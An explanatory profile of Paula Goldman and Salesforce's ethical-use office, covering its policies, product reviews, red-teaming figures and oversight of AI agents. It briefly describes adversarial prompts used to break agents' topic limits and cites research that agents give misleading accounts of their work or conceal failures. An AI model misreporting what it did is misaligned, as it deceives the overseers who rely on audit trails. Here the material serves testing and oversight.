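# Paula Goldman on trusted AI and guardrails for AI agents at Salesforce

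## Paula Goldman's career and her office at Salesforce

Paula Goldman is the Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer of Salesforce, an American company that sells business software over the internet. She is the first person to hold the post, which Salesforce created in 2018. She leads the Office of Ethical and Humane Use, which sets rules for how customers may use Salesforce's products and works with the company's engineers on their design. On the website for her book about AI at work, *Manage the Machine*, Goldman (2026) also gives her title as executive vice president of product and says she served on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress set up to advise the President.

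### What Salesforce sells

Salesforce's core product is customer relationship management (CRM) software, which gives a business a shared record of its customers. Salespeople use it to decide whom to call, service workers to see what a caller bought and complained about last time, and marketers to choose who gets an email. According to ITP Techblog's *Salesforce's responsible product boss on ethical data use*, the businesses that buy it serve hundreds of millions of people. Most of Goldman's problems arise because the people hurt by a bad prediction or a misleading chatbot are usually customers of Salesforce's customers, and Salesforce never meets them.

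The company's first AI features made predictions, such as which prospect was most likely to buy. Generative AI produces text, images or code, usually with a large language model, so it can also draft the sales email. A business gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out with little or no supervision of each one. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building and running these agents.

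A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact, such as a service agent telling a caller that the warranty covers a repair when it doesn't. A guardrail is a rule or technical control that restricts what an AI system may do or say. Rob Katz, who runs the product side of Goldman's office, gave ITP Techblog the example of a business that limits a customer-service agent to a few topics, such as returns, refunds and order tracking. Contract terms can also be guardrails. Katz cited the rule that customers may not let Salesforce's AI make legally significant decisions unless a human makes the final one.

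### From impact investing to the Ethical OS toolkit

Goldman holds a doctorate from Harvard, where she wrote her dissertation on how unorthodox ideas become mainstream. According to Salesforce's announcement of her appointment (2018), she managed an affordable private school in rural India and a group of very small businesses in post-war Bosnia, and founded an early online museum. She then led impact investing work at Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar. Impact investing means putting money into ventures meant to do social good as well as earn a return, and Goldman's job was partly to build a movement around it.

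In her last post at Omidyar Network, she headed its new Tech and Society Solutions Lab, which tried to do something similar for responsible technology. The lab supported outside groups, including the Center for Humane Technology. In August 2018 it released a guide called the Ethical Operating System, or Ethical OS, in partnership with the Institute for the Future, a non-profit that trains people in long-range forecasting. Omidyar Network aimed the guide at product managers, engineers and other "makers of tech", and nearly 20 companies, schools and start-ups were already piloting it at launch.

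The toolkit contains fourteen scenarios of technology going wrong, a checklist of eight risk zones, and seven strategies for acting on what the scenarios and checklist turn up. The Institute for the Future's *Designing an Ethical Operating System* lists all eight zones. Below, each zone is paired with a question in the toolkit's spirit. Most of the questions are adapted from examples that the law firm Foley Hoag selected.

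1. Truth, disinformation and propaganda: what do users expect you to measure or report accurately?
2. Addiction and the dopamine economy: could the design encourage moderate use?
3. Economic and asset inequalities: if the product replaces workers, what happens to them and to the places they live?
4. Machine ethics and algorithmic biases: who develops the algorithm, and is that group too uniform?
5. Surveillance state: how might a government or an army use this to watch its citizens?
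6. Data control and monetisation: do you need the data you collect, and do users know if you sell it?
7. Implicit trust and user understanding: can an ordinary person find, read and understand the terms of service?
8. Hateful and criminal actors: could someone use the product to hurt a person or commit a crime?

HKS Spotlight's *Ethical OS Toolkit* uses the example of a company that makes drones. Its engineers have probably already thought about privacy and about somebody arming the drones, but the instructions are to go through all 21 questions, including those that look irrelevant. In zone 5, the team has to imagine a society where drones are everywhere and ask which state agencies would want the footage. In zone 6, it considers whether the company should keep that footage at all. In Foley Hoag's reading of the guide, the relevant questions should become part of the design requirements.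 For the drone maker, that might mean deleting video after a few days or refusing certain buyers. Under one of the seven strategies, companies could pay outsiders "bounties" for spotting social risks, as they already pay hackers for reporting security flaws.

The public evidence on the toolkit is mostly about its reach rather than whether it works. HKS Spotlight reports that Juggernaut, an agency that helped to develop the toolkit, has trained more than 200 companies to use the checklist. At a workshop that the Institute for the Future ran with Stanford's design school, 27 students and alumni applied the questions to technologies of their choice and voted disinformation and data monetisation the most urgent zones. Neither figure is evidence that a team changed a product as a result. An otherwise enthusiastic review by Coyote Communications (2018) pointed out that the section on inequality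 never mentions access for people with disabilities, an omission the reviewer called inexcusable. Omidyar Network's later version, the Ethical Explorer Pack, does include exclusion among its topics, according to Built In's *The Responsible Tech Movement Just Got Its Field Guide*.

At the launch, Goldman said that security standards in the industry had inspired the toolkit. Two years later, at Salesforce, she again compared ethics to security. She said that worms and viruses had forced software companies to make security testing routine, and she thought ethics was at a similar point.

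### The Office of Ethical and Humane Use

The fullest account of the office is the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022), a case study with close ties to Salesforce. Two of its four lead authors worked in Goldman's organisation. A third came from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, where Goldman's lab had funded an earlier ethics toolkit, according to the university's announcement at the time. Salesforce also paid for two full-time employees on loan to the Forum to lead the project behind the case study's series. The dates and organisation charts are probably accurate, but these ties make the praise less credible.

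Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, announced the office in July 2018, a month after staff protested against the company's contract with the US border agency. He said he wanted a central office that would anticipate controversies, rather than to play "ethics whack-a-mole" with one after another. In 2020, Salesforce described the office's mandate in very broad terms, as ensuring that the company's technology served "to help, not harm, society" and upheld basic human rights. Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025), which Goldman co-signed, gives a more workable description of the office as a central body that guides the design, development and use of the company's technologies.

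Goldman sat on the office's Ethical Use Advisory Council as an outside expert before she took over the office in January 2019. She reported at first to Tony Prophet, the Chief Equality Officer. By 2021 Salesforce had moved the office into its product organisation and brought several scattered groups under Goldman, including the ethical AI practice that Kathy Baxter, a Salesforce researcher, had been building since 2016.

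The Advisory Council includes executives, front-line employees below the rank of vice president, and outsiders from universities and civil society, such as human rights advocates and AI ethics researchers. It meets every quarter, and smaller groups of members meet more often on urgent questions. Salesforce pays the outside members and the front-line employees for their time. According to the World Economic Forum, the company has told them that being paid should not stop them from holding it to account. Goldman says the question "whose ethics?" comes up constantly in this work. She has a council because a company with customers in every industry has no ready answer of its own.

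The office's work falls roughly into policy, product and culture. The policy team, which dates from 2019, looks at how customers use the software and drafts the acceptable use policy, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses. The office's product staff work with engineers to find risks before launch and build in safeguards. Goldman told Canadian Business in *'All of a Sudden the Moment Is Here'* that accessibility and inclusive design are a separate part of her job. She now has a team dedicated to this subject, which the Ethical OS left out of its section on inequality.

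"Ethics is not a checklist, it's a mindset," Goldman said in the 2020 Salesforce article, although she had launched a checklist two years earlier. Salesforce has several formal ways of encouraging that mindset. The World Economic Forum counted 4,900 new employees who went through an ethics session over two years and more than 14,000 recipients of an internal newsletter. I suspect most managers would agree that the planning document in which every Salesforce team ranks its goals for the year is more important. Goldman's staff try to get specific commitments into it, such as a product team's agreement to submit a given feature for ethics review. Colleagues can see these goals and executives track them, so they are harder to ignore than a newsletter.

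### Her case for putting ethics in product strategy

Goldman has explained the reasoning behind this arrangement in short comments for a panel on responsible AI, whose members vote on a statement and explain their votes. MIT Sloan Management Review collects her answers on its *Paula Goldman* page.

Goldman disagreed that companies should tie responsible AI to their corporate social responsibility work. She wrote that aligning the two is "no doubt helpful", but that technology ethics "drives at business fundamentals", and her team sits in product strategy so that it can shape what the company builds. Timing and access matter to this argument as much as principle. A social responsibility department typically handles donations, volunteering and reporting. It may not hear about a feature until customers do, when the choices about data and defaults are already hard to undo.

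Goldman strongly disagreed that responsible AI constrains innovation. She argued that principles and guardrails reduce harm and build trust, which makes it possible to do more with AI. She also said that work against bias makes models more accurate. That claim is easier to test, since a recruiting tool that wrongly marks down women is also worse at identifying good candidates. But her strong disagreement seems overstated as a general rule, because Salesforce itself decided in 2017 not to develop facial recognition, citing concerns about accuracy, bias and privacy. That may well have been the right decision, and the company says it turned to other technologies instead, but it was still a constraint. It would be more defensible to claim that the benefits of such constraints outweigh the opportunities they rule out, though Goldman's comment includes no figures to support that.

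Goldman voted neither for nor against having one central function manage responsible AI. Engineering, security, legal and product teams each handle part of the work, and she thinks they have to. But she objects to their working "completely independently", so she wants an oversight function with a view of the whole. Her own office works much like this, reviewing and advising while other teams build.

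In one vote, Goldman strongly agreed that responsible AI programmes effectively address the risks of AI tools from outside suppliers, but her explanation covers only what companies must do and gives no reason to think they are doing it.

### How far the office can say no

An ethics office inside a company is weakened because its budget and its staff's careers depend on revenue from the products and contracts it is supposed to question. Moving Salesforce's office into the product organisation probably both helped and hurt. Goldman's staff see features earlier than they would from an equality department, but they now belong to the organisation that wants to ship those features, and Goldman is one of its executives.

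The office's formal power over sales is to recommend. The Advisory Council advises Goldman's team, the team takes a proposal to top management, and in 2022 Salesforce's two chief executives made the final decision. Some of these proposals have lost the company potential business. For example, customers may not use its e-commerce platform to sell assault weapons to private individuals. Fortune (2018) reported that Benioff rejected calls to cancel the border contract, but that was before the office existed, so his decision is weak evidence of what Goldman could do in a similar case today.

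Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) comes closest to stating publicly whether Goldman's office can block a product. It says higher-risk generative AI features go through a review that "includes approvals from security, ethics, and product legal teams, among others". On a plain reading, ethics staff can hold up a launch by withholding their approval. The sentence doesn't specify who decides which features count as higher risk, or whether a senior executive can overrule a refusal. In the 2020 article, staff researcher Emily Witt described a risk tool that would let product teams assess their own work and conclude, "We won't ship the product until it's been tweaked." Because the product teams would make that decision themselves, her remark isn't evidence that the office has a veto. Neither is the facial recognition decision, which came a year before the office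 was created.

Goldman can reach the board without going through the managers whose products she reviews. According to the same Salesforce report, she meets the board's Cybersecurity and Privacy Committee every quarter to give updates and receive feedback on AI priorities. The committee could back her if a product chief wanted to launch over her objections. Salesforce has not said, in its public descriptions of those meetings, whether the committee has ever had to do so.

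## Principles, rules for customers and product reviews

Goldman's office works with written standards at three levels: a few short principles describing the kind of AI Salesforce wants to build, contract terms restricting what customers may do with it, and a review before launch to find ways a particular product could hurt someone. The principles are the vaguest and require the company to give up the least, so the contracts and reviews are better evidence of what it will sacrifice.

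### From the 2018 principles to guidelines for agents

Salesforce drew up its Trusted AI Principles in 2018, before Goldman took over the office. The principles are that AI should be responsible, accountable, transparent, empowering and inclusive, with no mention of accuracy. "Responsible" mostly concerns human rights and data protection, and "accountable" means seeking feedback and acting on it.

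In February 2023, about ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Goldman and Baxter (2023), in *Generative AI*, added five guidelines for software that writes text or code. Salesforce gives examples under most of them:

1. Accuracy: cite sources, flag the statistics and dates that a user should double-check, and don't let AI put code into live use without human review.
2. Safety: test for bias and toxic output, protect personal data, and send new code to a test environment first.
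3. Honesty: get consent for the data used in training, and tell people when AI has produced what they are reading.
4. Empowerment: decide which jobs to automate fully and which need human judgement.
5. Sustainability: use a smaller model where it does the job as well.

Salesforce kept the five headings when it adapted the guidelines for agents, but changed some of the advice under them. In 2023, accuracy depended partly on customers training models on their own data. In Salesforce's 2025 impact report, it depends more on limiting an agent's topics and specifying which actions it may take on a person's behalf. Under empowerment, designers now also have to plan how an agent hands a case to a human. These changes make sense because an agent may issue a refund before anyone can catch the mistake, while a salesperson can correct a bad draft before sending it.

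Goldman told Canadian Business that accuracy was "one of the top principles" for generative AI because businesses depend on it. She elaborated in 2026 in CXOTalk's *Salesforce’s Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*, saying that a user can ask a generative model the same question ten times and get ten different answers. She said this is great for creative writing but less so for a multinational whose answer has legal implications.

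That is an argument for consistency rather than accuracy, since an agent could give every caller the same wrong deadline for returns. Goldman's remedy for wrong answers is grounding, which means giving the model correct, up-to-date information and directing it to answer from that.

### The two acceptable use policies

Every Salesforce customer agrees to a general acceptable use policy, and an AI policy from August 2023 applies on top of it. Goldman supervised the writing of the AI policy, according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce Releases AI Acceptable Use Policy*. She told Canadian Business that, to her knowledge, the policy was the first of its kind for business software.

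Salesforce's general policy for customers, the *Acceptable Use and External-Facing Services Policy* (2025), bars them from using the company's services to support terrorism, send spam, run a gambling operation, mine bitcoin or mislead people about voting. They also may not present deepfakes as genuine to sway an audience, or use a service where its failure could kill or seriously injure someone. Another clause, which protects only the company, forbids any use that would "disparage Salesforce".

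Salesforce originally wrote the AI policy for generative AI. The current text, Salesforce's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), also covers its predictive AI and outside AI products that connect to its services. Customers may not use any of this AI to:

- explicitly predict or categorise people by protected characteristics, such as race, religion, health or likelihood of committing a crime (tools for detecting fraud or reducing bias are exempt);
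- score people on their behaviour or personality if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting;
- infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- build facial recognition databases, or identify people in public in real time for the police unless the law expressly allows it;
- manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or economic situation;
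- generate individual advice that would normally come from a licensed professional, such as a lawyer;
- create or share child sexual abuse material.

Salesforce also bans customers from using generative AI to develop or sell weapons, produce political campaign material for the public, or create sexually explicit content. Several items on the longer list closely follow the prohibited practices in the EU's AI Act. Customers in Europe have to obey that law anyway, so the policy matters more in places with no such law.

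Despite its ban on professional advice, the policy allows AI to assist a professional, for example by summarising a file, if a qualified person reviews the output. It doesn't clearly allow AI to draft the advice itself. Salesforce's *Trust in the Era of Agents*, a 2026 summary of its second impact report, describes a looser rule, under which customers may not give such advice directly to end users "without qualified professional review and approval". A law firm that wants AI to write a first draft would probably prefer that version, but it has agreed to the policy.

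Goldman's example in the CXOTalk interview is safe under either wording. The accounting firm 1-800Accountant lets AI answer questions about whether a tax return has been filed but passes questions about tax strategy to a human.

Customers must also tell people when they are dealing directly with an automated system, including an Agentforce agent or a voice bot. This rule doesn't apply when a human is in the loop (a person reviews or approves each AI output before it takes effect). A shop whose staff check every AI-drafted reply doesn't have to disclose the AI under this clause, but it still can't pass off automated content as human work. Customers must offer a way to reach a human only when the law requires it.

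The strictest general rule concerns automated decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". CIO Dive reported a ban on automating decisions with legal effects when the policy came out in 2023. Under the current text, a customer may use Salesforce's AI in such a decision only if:

- a human makes the final decision and considers factors beyond the AI's recommendation;
- the customer is open about the AI's role and the logic of the process;
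- the person affected has a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision.

### A lender that screens loan applications

The policy doesn't define "similarly significant", but the phrase resembles one in the EU's data protection law, which gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The rule therefore probably covers lending, including car loans.

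The lender could have the AI check that each file is complete, summarise it and recommend a decision. A loan officer then reads the summary, notices a letter from the applicant's new employer that the AI gave little weight, and approves the loan. If the officer refuses the loan, the lender has to be able to explain the main reasons for the decision and the AI's part in it. An agent could also answer applicants' questions about the progress of their applications, as long as it identifies itself as AI. It shouldn't tell them which loan suits their finances, because that comes close to individual financial advice.

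The lender could not let the AI refuse everyone below a certain score, or have one officer click "confirm" on all 400 recommendations in one morning. The officer would technically be making the final decision, but plainly without considering anything beyond the AI's recommendation. A careful review may leave much the same record, a recommendation followed by a human's approval, so Salesforce would have to look at how long the officer spent and how often the officer disagreed.

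If the company made payday loans, it could not use the AI in an automated decision process, even with a human making the final decision. Salesforce evidently doesn't think human review is enough in that business.

The policy's wording is also unclear on credit scoring. Customers may not explicitly predict protected characteristics, which include "financial status", and a credit score is arguably such a prediction. But a ban on all credit scoring would make the special rule for payday lenders largely redundant, so the policy more likely allows ordinary lenders to assess whether an applicant can repay, subject to the rule on human decisions. A careful lender would get that confirmed in writing, especially since the policy makes customers responsible for determining whether their use of the technology is safe.

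### The Trusted AI Review

The policies cover what customers do after they buy. Product managers in Goldman's office run the Trusted AI Review for Salesforce's own products. Salesforce's 2025 report describes the process and applies it to an agent that emails potential customers, answers their questions and books sales calls.

1. The product team submits a request and answers questions designed to bring out risks. Reviewers score the answers and give priority to high-risk products.
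2. A reviewer meets the team to establish what the product is for, what technology it uses and who will use it. The sales agent writes to people outside the company who may never have asked to hear from it.
3. The reviewer lists what could go wrong and sorts the scenarios into categories of harm. For the sales agent, these included abusive replies, biased answers, leaks of customer data and emails that no manager had seen.
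4. The reviewer rates each risk without any safeguards (the inherent risk) and again with them (the residual risk). According to Salesforce's 2025 filing under the G7's Hiroshima process, the scores reflect severity and frequency.
5. Reviewers and engineers agree on mitigations. Here, the agent holds its emails in batches for a while by default so that a manager can read them, and it passes unfamiliar subjects to a human.
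6. If a mitigation needs checking, a separate testing team in the office tries it out.
7. The reviewer records the results in a standard template. Any open problem goes into the engineers' ordinary bug tracker, with an owner, a severity score and a deadline.

The last step gives Goldman's staff more influence than the principles do. Salesforce says that an unresolved ethics bug can block or delay a launch, like any other critical bug. Engineers already know how to handle a bug with a deadline, but they can more easily put off acting on a memo about fairness.

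The example also shows how much residual risk Salesforce was prepared to accept. The agent's emails were stored separately, in each potential customer's record, so a manager had no good way to see everything it was sending. Salesforce acknowledged the weakness and said dashboards were in development, but it described the email feature as already in use.

A second case involved a tool that summarises students' records for university advisers. The reviewers worried that it would repeat stereotypes from old notes, or invent something that made a student miss an opportunity. They approved it with instructions to avoid assumptions about demographic groups, and advisers could edit each summary before saving it. Salesforce had tested the tool for bias. The reviewers suggested more tests, but the published case doesn't include any results from them.

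Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report* says the company reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 customer-facing features between February 2025 and January 2026, or about twelve a week. Software now does the first sorting, and product teams are expected to sign a statement before launch that they have met the company's standards. Automatic sorting is probably unavoidable at this volume, but a team that underestimates its risks in the initial questionnaire may never get a full review. The report doesn't show how many products were approved, changed, delayed or refused. Its outside auditor checked selected environmental and employee data, but not the review counts.

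### The red-teaming figures

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. Salesforce tests for both deliberate attacks and what it calls benign misuse, where an ordinary user unintentionally gets a biased or false answer. Some of the testing is manual, including contests among employees. The company also uses "fuzzing", in which software generates many variations on attacks that have already worked.

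Rob Katz told ITP Techblog that Salesforce tested Agentforce's limits on an agent's topics with 8,000 hostile prompts built from made-up customer data. In a pilot with the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, his team wanted to check that "Pedro" got the same treatment as "Peter", and that a debit card worked as well as an American Express Platinum card. Katz said the topic limits held up very well, but he gave no failure rate.

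By September 2024, according to Salesforce, its teams had carried out 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises on its generative AI. The company reported two numerical results from testing before launch:

- Toxic, biased or unsafe outputs from an AI marketing feature fell by 35%.
- Biased outputs in content generated with a partner, a firm that installs Salesforce's software for clients, fell from 69% to 4%.

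Salesforce published these figures without the number of prompts, the test questions or the standard for calling an output biased. It also didn't give the starting rate for the 35% reduction. The reduction could be from 20 bad outputs in 100 to 13, which would still leave a feature that few companies could use, or from 20 in 10,000 to 13, which would be a small improvement to a good one.

The partner's 69% bias rate almost certainly came from prompts chosen to provoke bias, since nobody could sell a product that was biased that often in normal use. The drop to 4% is large enough that some real improvement seems likely. How far it would carry over to new prompts depends on whether the testers reused the questions they had used to design the fix. Salesforce warns in the same filing that a model can score especially well on a public benchmark because it has trained on the test data.

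The filing is also inconsistent about when testing happens and who does it. Salesforce writes that all testing takes place inside the company and before launch, yet it also describes hiring outside testers and paying "bug bounties" for problems found after launch. Under the later practice described in the FY26 report, teams may retest after an update. This leaves retesting optional, which is rather weak for an agent whose underlying model can change several times a year.

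### The firearms restriction

In May 2019, The Washington Post reported that Salesforce had changed its general policy to restrict customers that sold certain guns. The newspaper named Camping World, an outdoor retailer, as a customer the change could affect. The current clause applies worldwide to advertising or selling the listed weapons to private citizens.

The clause covers automatic firearms, guns without serial numbers, 3D-printed guns and one type of .50-calibre rifle. It also covers any semi-automatic gun that takes a detachable magazine and has at least one of several features, such as a folding stock, a flash suppressor or, on a rifle, a pistol grip. The US federal ban on assault weapons that expired in 2004 generally required two such features, so Salesforce's rule is stricter. The clause's list of parts includes magazines that hold more than ten rounds.

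An outdoor shop can still use Salesforce to sell bolt-action hunting rifles, and a manufacturer can use it to sell to the police. Read literally, the clause also lets a retailer sell the listed guns through other software while using Salesforce for tents and boots. The rule therefore limits the use of Salesforce in these sales more than the sales themselves, and a large retailer could get around it by running two systems.

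Many of these sales are legal in much of the United States, and gun owners can reasonably ask why a software supplier should have a say in them. Salesforce would have to answer that it may choose what its product helps to sell. That position is fair for a company with competitors, but it weakens as it becomes harder for customers to switch.

This rule is easy to enforce because an employee can check a retailer's website for guns. Finding out whether a loan officer really thought about an application is much harder. Breaking either policy is a "material breach" of the customer's contract, which normally gives Salesforce grounds to end it. Salesforce's 2025 report lists enforcement as a step in the policy team's process. It doesn't include the number of customers who have received a warning or lost access, so outsiders can't tell how often the company enforces these policies.

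### Border and immigration agencies

The dispute over border agencies is a harder test because the protesters objected to the customer as much as to what it did with the software. In June 2018, while the US government was separating migrant families, more than 650 employees signed a letter asking Benioff to reconsider the company's work for Customs and Border Protection. The agency was using Salesforce for recruiting, among other things. Benioff said he opposed the separations but kept the contract, arguing that the agency wasn't using the software to carry them out.

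Salesforce still reasons in much the same way. According to the 2025 impact report, when it considers a new rule, it looks at "the direct product use case" and its possible connection to harm. Recruitment software has a weak direct connection to family separation, but that did not matter to the employees who signed the letter, because an agency that hires faster can do more of everything, including what they objected to.

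The argument resumed in October 2025, when The New York Times reported that Salesforce had pitched its AI to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to help the agency hire thousands of officers. In February 2026, Wired reported that employees were circulating a letter urging Benioff to denounce ICE's conduct and stop ICE agents from using the company's software.

The current policies would not have prevented the hiring work. Choosing whom to employ surely has a "similarly significant" effect on applicants, so a human at ICE would have to make each final decision and applicants would have a right to an explanation. With those conditions met, the AI could summarise and rank applications. The same conditions would apply if an agency used the AI to help decide whether to detain someone. The agency also could not use the AI to sort people explicitly by ethnic origin, or to predict crimes from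 personality profiles alone. These rules protect the people an agency makes decisions about, but they don't address whether Salesforce should help the agency grow.

The general policy comes closest to that question in a clause on private prisons. Customers may not use Salesforce's services to directly manage, as the primary operator, a for-profit prison or detention centre in the United States. The definition includes centres that hold people waiting for an "administrative proceeding", which seems to cover immigration detention. A company that runs such a centre for ICE therefore can't manage it with Salesforce, but the clause doesn't stop ICE from using Salesforce to hire the officers who send people there.

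Salesforce can write a rule about a whole line of business when its leaders want one, as it has for private prisons and certain guns. A similar rule for immigration enforcement would need top management's approval, and Benioff has defended the government work since 2018.

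## Keeping people in charge of AI agents

Salesforce's AI policy requires a human to make the final decision on a loan or a job application. Most of an agent's work is much more trivial, and there is too much of it for anyone to check. In a September 2026 interview with CXOTalk, Goldman gave the example of an agent that goes through 50,000 data points on the way to its goal. She said making a person verify each one would defeat the point of having an agent.

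She therefore prefers "human at the helm" to "human in the loop". The human at the helm sets the agent's goal and limits in advance and gets an alert when something looks wrong. That person doesn't check every step but is still accountable for the result.

### From too little trust to too much

Goldman said in an interview for Thriving on Overload, *Paula Goldman on trust patterns, intentional orchestration, enhancing human connection* (2025), that Salesforce coined the phrase around 2023. The older phrase suited software that made a recommendation and left the decision to a person. Goldman told CXOTalk that the older phrase came from Cold War missile-detection systems, and that after ChatGPT people took it to mean editing an AI's draft before sending it.

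Goldman set out the new idea in a Salesforce essay, *Trusted AI Needs a Human at the Helm* (March 2024). She wrote that people would steer the ship without always rowing the boat. Salesforce was then selling an assistant that she expected to turn into an agent "someday", and she described AI as a copilot rather than an autopilot. Agents arrived soon afterwards, and human checking fell considerably, though the "human at the helm" slogan stayed the same.

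At a Fortune conference in London in April 2024, Goldman warned that distrust could cause the next "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dry up (Rogelberg, 2024, *The next AI winter could be caused by users' trust issues*). In one Salesforce survey, 63% of workers said human oversight would build their trust in AI. In another, of nearly 6,000 people, only 10% trusted AI to operate autonomously at the time, according to Digiday's *Salesforce finds AI co-workers are officially here*. These results were consistent with her warning, and they gave Salesforce a commercial reason to promote human control.

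No AI winter followed, and by 2026 Goldman was talking more about people who trust AI too much. She told CXOTalk that when lawyers first filed briefs citing cases an AI had made up, she thought it was a novelty that people would soon learn to avoid. A public tracker she follows has since listed more than 1,000 such incidents.

Goldman's book *Manage the Machine*, published on 15 September 2026, is a guide to working with AI tools. Its main idea is that anyone who uses agents is now a manager and has to learn to delegate. The book covers business functions from sales and customer service to hiring and legal work, and concludes with how to keep humans in charge. Goldman writes on her website that friends began asking her anxious questions about work after ChatGPT came out. The publisher's page for the book opens with praise from Benioff, who is not a neutral reviewer. In *What Is Actually New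 About the AI Revolution?*, published the day before the book, Goldman (2026) called for "a clearer map" of what AI can and can't do.

### Mindful friction and the other product patterns

In 2024, Salesforce described a set of standard design features, or "patterns", for keeping users in control of its AI products. It grouped them into five categories, and its examples fit them roughly as follows:

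1. Mindful friction: the product pauses so that the user has to think, for example by asking for confirmation before the AI changes data.
2. Awareness of AI: a "sparkles" icon marks generative features.
3. Bias and toxicity safeguards: standing instructions tell the model to avoid hateful language and can tell it to ignore a person's race or age.
4. Explainability and accuracy: the AI cites its sources so that a user can look them up.
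5. Hallucination reduction: policies and instructions narrow what the AI may generate.

Salesforce's marketing tool is the best example of mindful friction. Suppose a shop wants to email people who might buy running shoes, and the AI suggests targeting men aged 18 to 35. The tool lists those attributes but leaves the boxes unchecked, so the marketer has to tick them deliberately. If a marketer in a hurry ticks nothing, women and older runners aren't excluded.

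A confirmation button is much less effective when the user is distracted, because they can click it without reading and send the bad email anyway. Salesforce gave "send" the same colour as "edit" so that the design wouldn't nudge people towards sending. That may help a little, but the unchecked boxes are the better design because they don't depend on anyone paying attention.

Leaving the boxes for demographic fields unchecked doesn't stop a model from using substitutes for them. Postcodes, for example, often correlate with race or income, so Salesforce added a warning when a model uses them. Goldman told the Fortune conference that she expected systems to get better at detecting such cases and prompting people to take a second look. Salesforce's description of the patterns gives no figures for how often users change their minds after a pause or warning, which is the main thing a customer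 would want to know.

### An agent for tax season

1-800Accountant, the accounting firm that leaves tax strategy to humans, gets many questions from small businesses every tax season. The agent below illustrates how such a firm could apply the controls Goldman described to CXOTalk, but it is not a description of the firm's actual settings.

1. **Goal.** The agent tells customers where their tax return stands and which documents are missing.
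2. **Topics.** It may discuss filing status, documents and appointments. Tax strategy, investments and other people's accounts are out of bounds. Goldman considers setting these boundaries the most important step.
3. **Approved knowledge.** It answers only from the customer's file and the firm's current help pages.
4. **Fixed rules.** Because a language model is probabilistic, ordinary software handles anything that mustn't vary: the agent can't open a file before an identity check, and it can say "filed" only if the filing record does. The model is still useful for understanding that "did my taxes go through?" and "has the government got my stuff?" are the same question.
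5. **Advance testing.** Staff ask one question in 20 different ways and compare the answers. They also try to talk the agent into giving tax advice.
6. **Escalation.** When a customer asks whether to turn the business into a corporation, the agent passes the conversation to an accountant. The accountant can hand the customer back to the agent to book a follow-up. Goldman expects this kind of back and forth to become normal.
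7. **Audit trail.** The system records each question and reply, the files the agent opened and the point where a person took over.
8. **Anomaly alerts.** The manager decides in advance what counts as unusual, such as a run of "thumbs down" ratings or any reply that mentions a specific deduction.

Goldman calls audit trails "receipts". She told CXOTalk that customers can show them to an outside auditor, though she thinks such auditing is at a very early stage. Salesforce's alerts come from a "command centre" that summarises what hundreds of agents are doing and picks out anomalies.

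A receipt is only as reliable as what the system records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents can give misleading accounts of what they did or write reports that conceal a failure. The audit trail should therefore come from the software that opens files and sends messages, rather than from the agent's own summary of its work.

Topic limits and fixed rules can stop a wrong answer from reaching the customer, but an alert may come days after the answer. By then, a business owner who was wrongly told that a return had been filed could have missed the deadline. The risk grows if the agent can file documents as well as look them up. Goldman told CXOTalk that a company should think through the possible failures before it lets an agent "write and not just read information".

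### What the alerts miss

An invented example shows how much a human at the helm can overlook. Suppose the tax agent handles 10,000 conversations and gets 200 of them wrong. The alerts catch 80% of the errors but also wrongly flag 5% of the good conversations.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

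Staff review 650 conversations instead of 10,000. If they recognise every error in those 650, they find 160 and miss the 40 in conversations they don't review. About three in four of the conversations they read are fine, so they are mostly confirming that nothing is wrong.

Spot checks don't easily find the other 40. A random sample of 200 unflagged conversations would contain slightly less than one error on average, so a manager who read them could easily find none and conclude that the alerts work perfectly. Looking for errors through another channel, such as complaints or rejected tax returns, would be more effective.

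The 2% error rate is also invented, and a real one would depend heavily on the task. In 2025, Salesforce researchers published CRMArena-Pro, a test of agents on simulated sales and service work. The best agents completed about 58% of the tasks when a single exchange was enough, and about 35% when they had to go back and forth with the user. Those agents ran on models that are now well over a year old, so the scores are only a rough starting point for estimating what a business would get today. The gap between the two scores is still a good reason to test whole conversations instead of single questions.

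Salesforce's newer results come from tests of the monitoring rather than the agents. In *Guarding the Agentic Conversation*, Joseph, Venkit and colleagues (2026) tested A2X Guard, a system Salesforce developed with help from Goldman's office. It sits between a company's systems and outside agents, such as a shopper's personal assistant. It checks each message against the conversation so far and the company's written policies, then lets the message through, holds it for a human or blocks it.

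The test used 391 conversations containing 1,608 policy violations. A2X Guard caught 75% of the violations and missed about 400. It wrongly flagged about 2.3% of harmless messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, caught 79% of the violations but wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless messages.

The false alarms matter more than the small difference in detection. If the same rates applied to the 10,000 tax conversations, staff using A2X Guard would review about 375 and miss 50 errors. With the general-purpose model, they would review nearly 3,400 to find eight more errors. Joseph and colleagues say that teams facing that many false alarms turn their safeguards off, which seems right. But Salesforce was testing its own product, and the test covered agents talking to other agents, so the rates may not hold for customers asking about their tax.

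### Deciding what to delegate

Goldman wants companies to ask both whether AI can do a task and whether it should. She told CXOTalk about a friend at a healthcare company where AI could easily schedule appointments. The company doesn't use it to schedule the first appointment after a serious diagnosis, because that call also starts a relationship with a frightened patient.

She made a similar point in a story she told Thriving on Overload. A British town council gave its social workers a tool that wrote up their notes from home visits, so that they could go straight home afterwards. They rejected it because they wanted to go back to the office and talk through hard cases with colleagues instead of burdening their spouses. The AI could write the notes well, but the council had overlooked the conversations people had while typing them.

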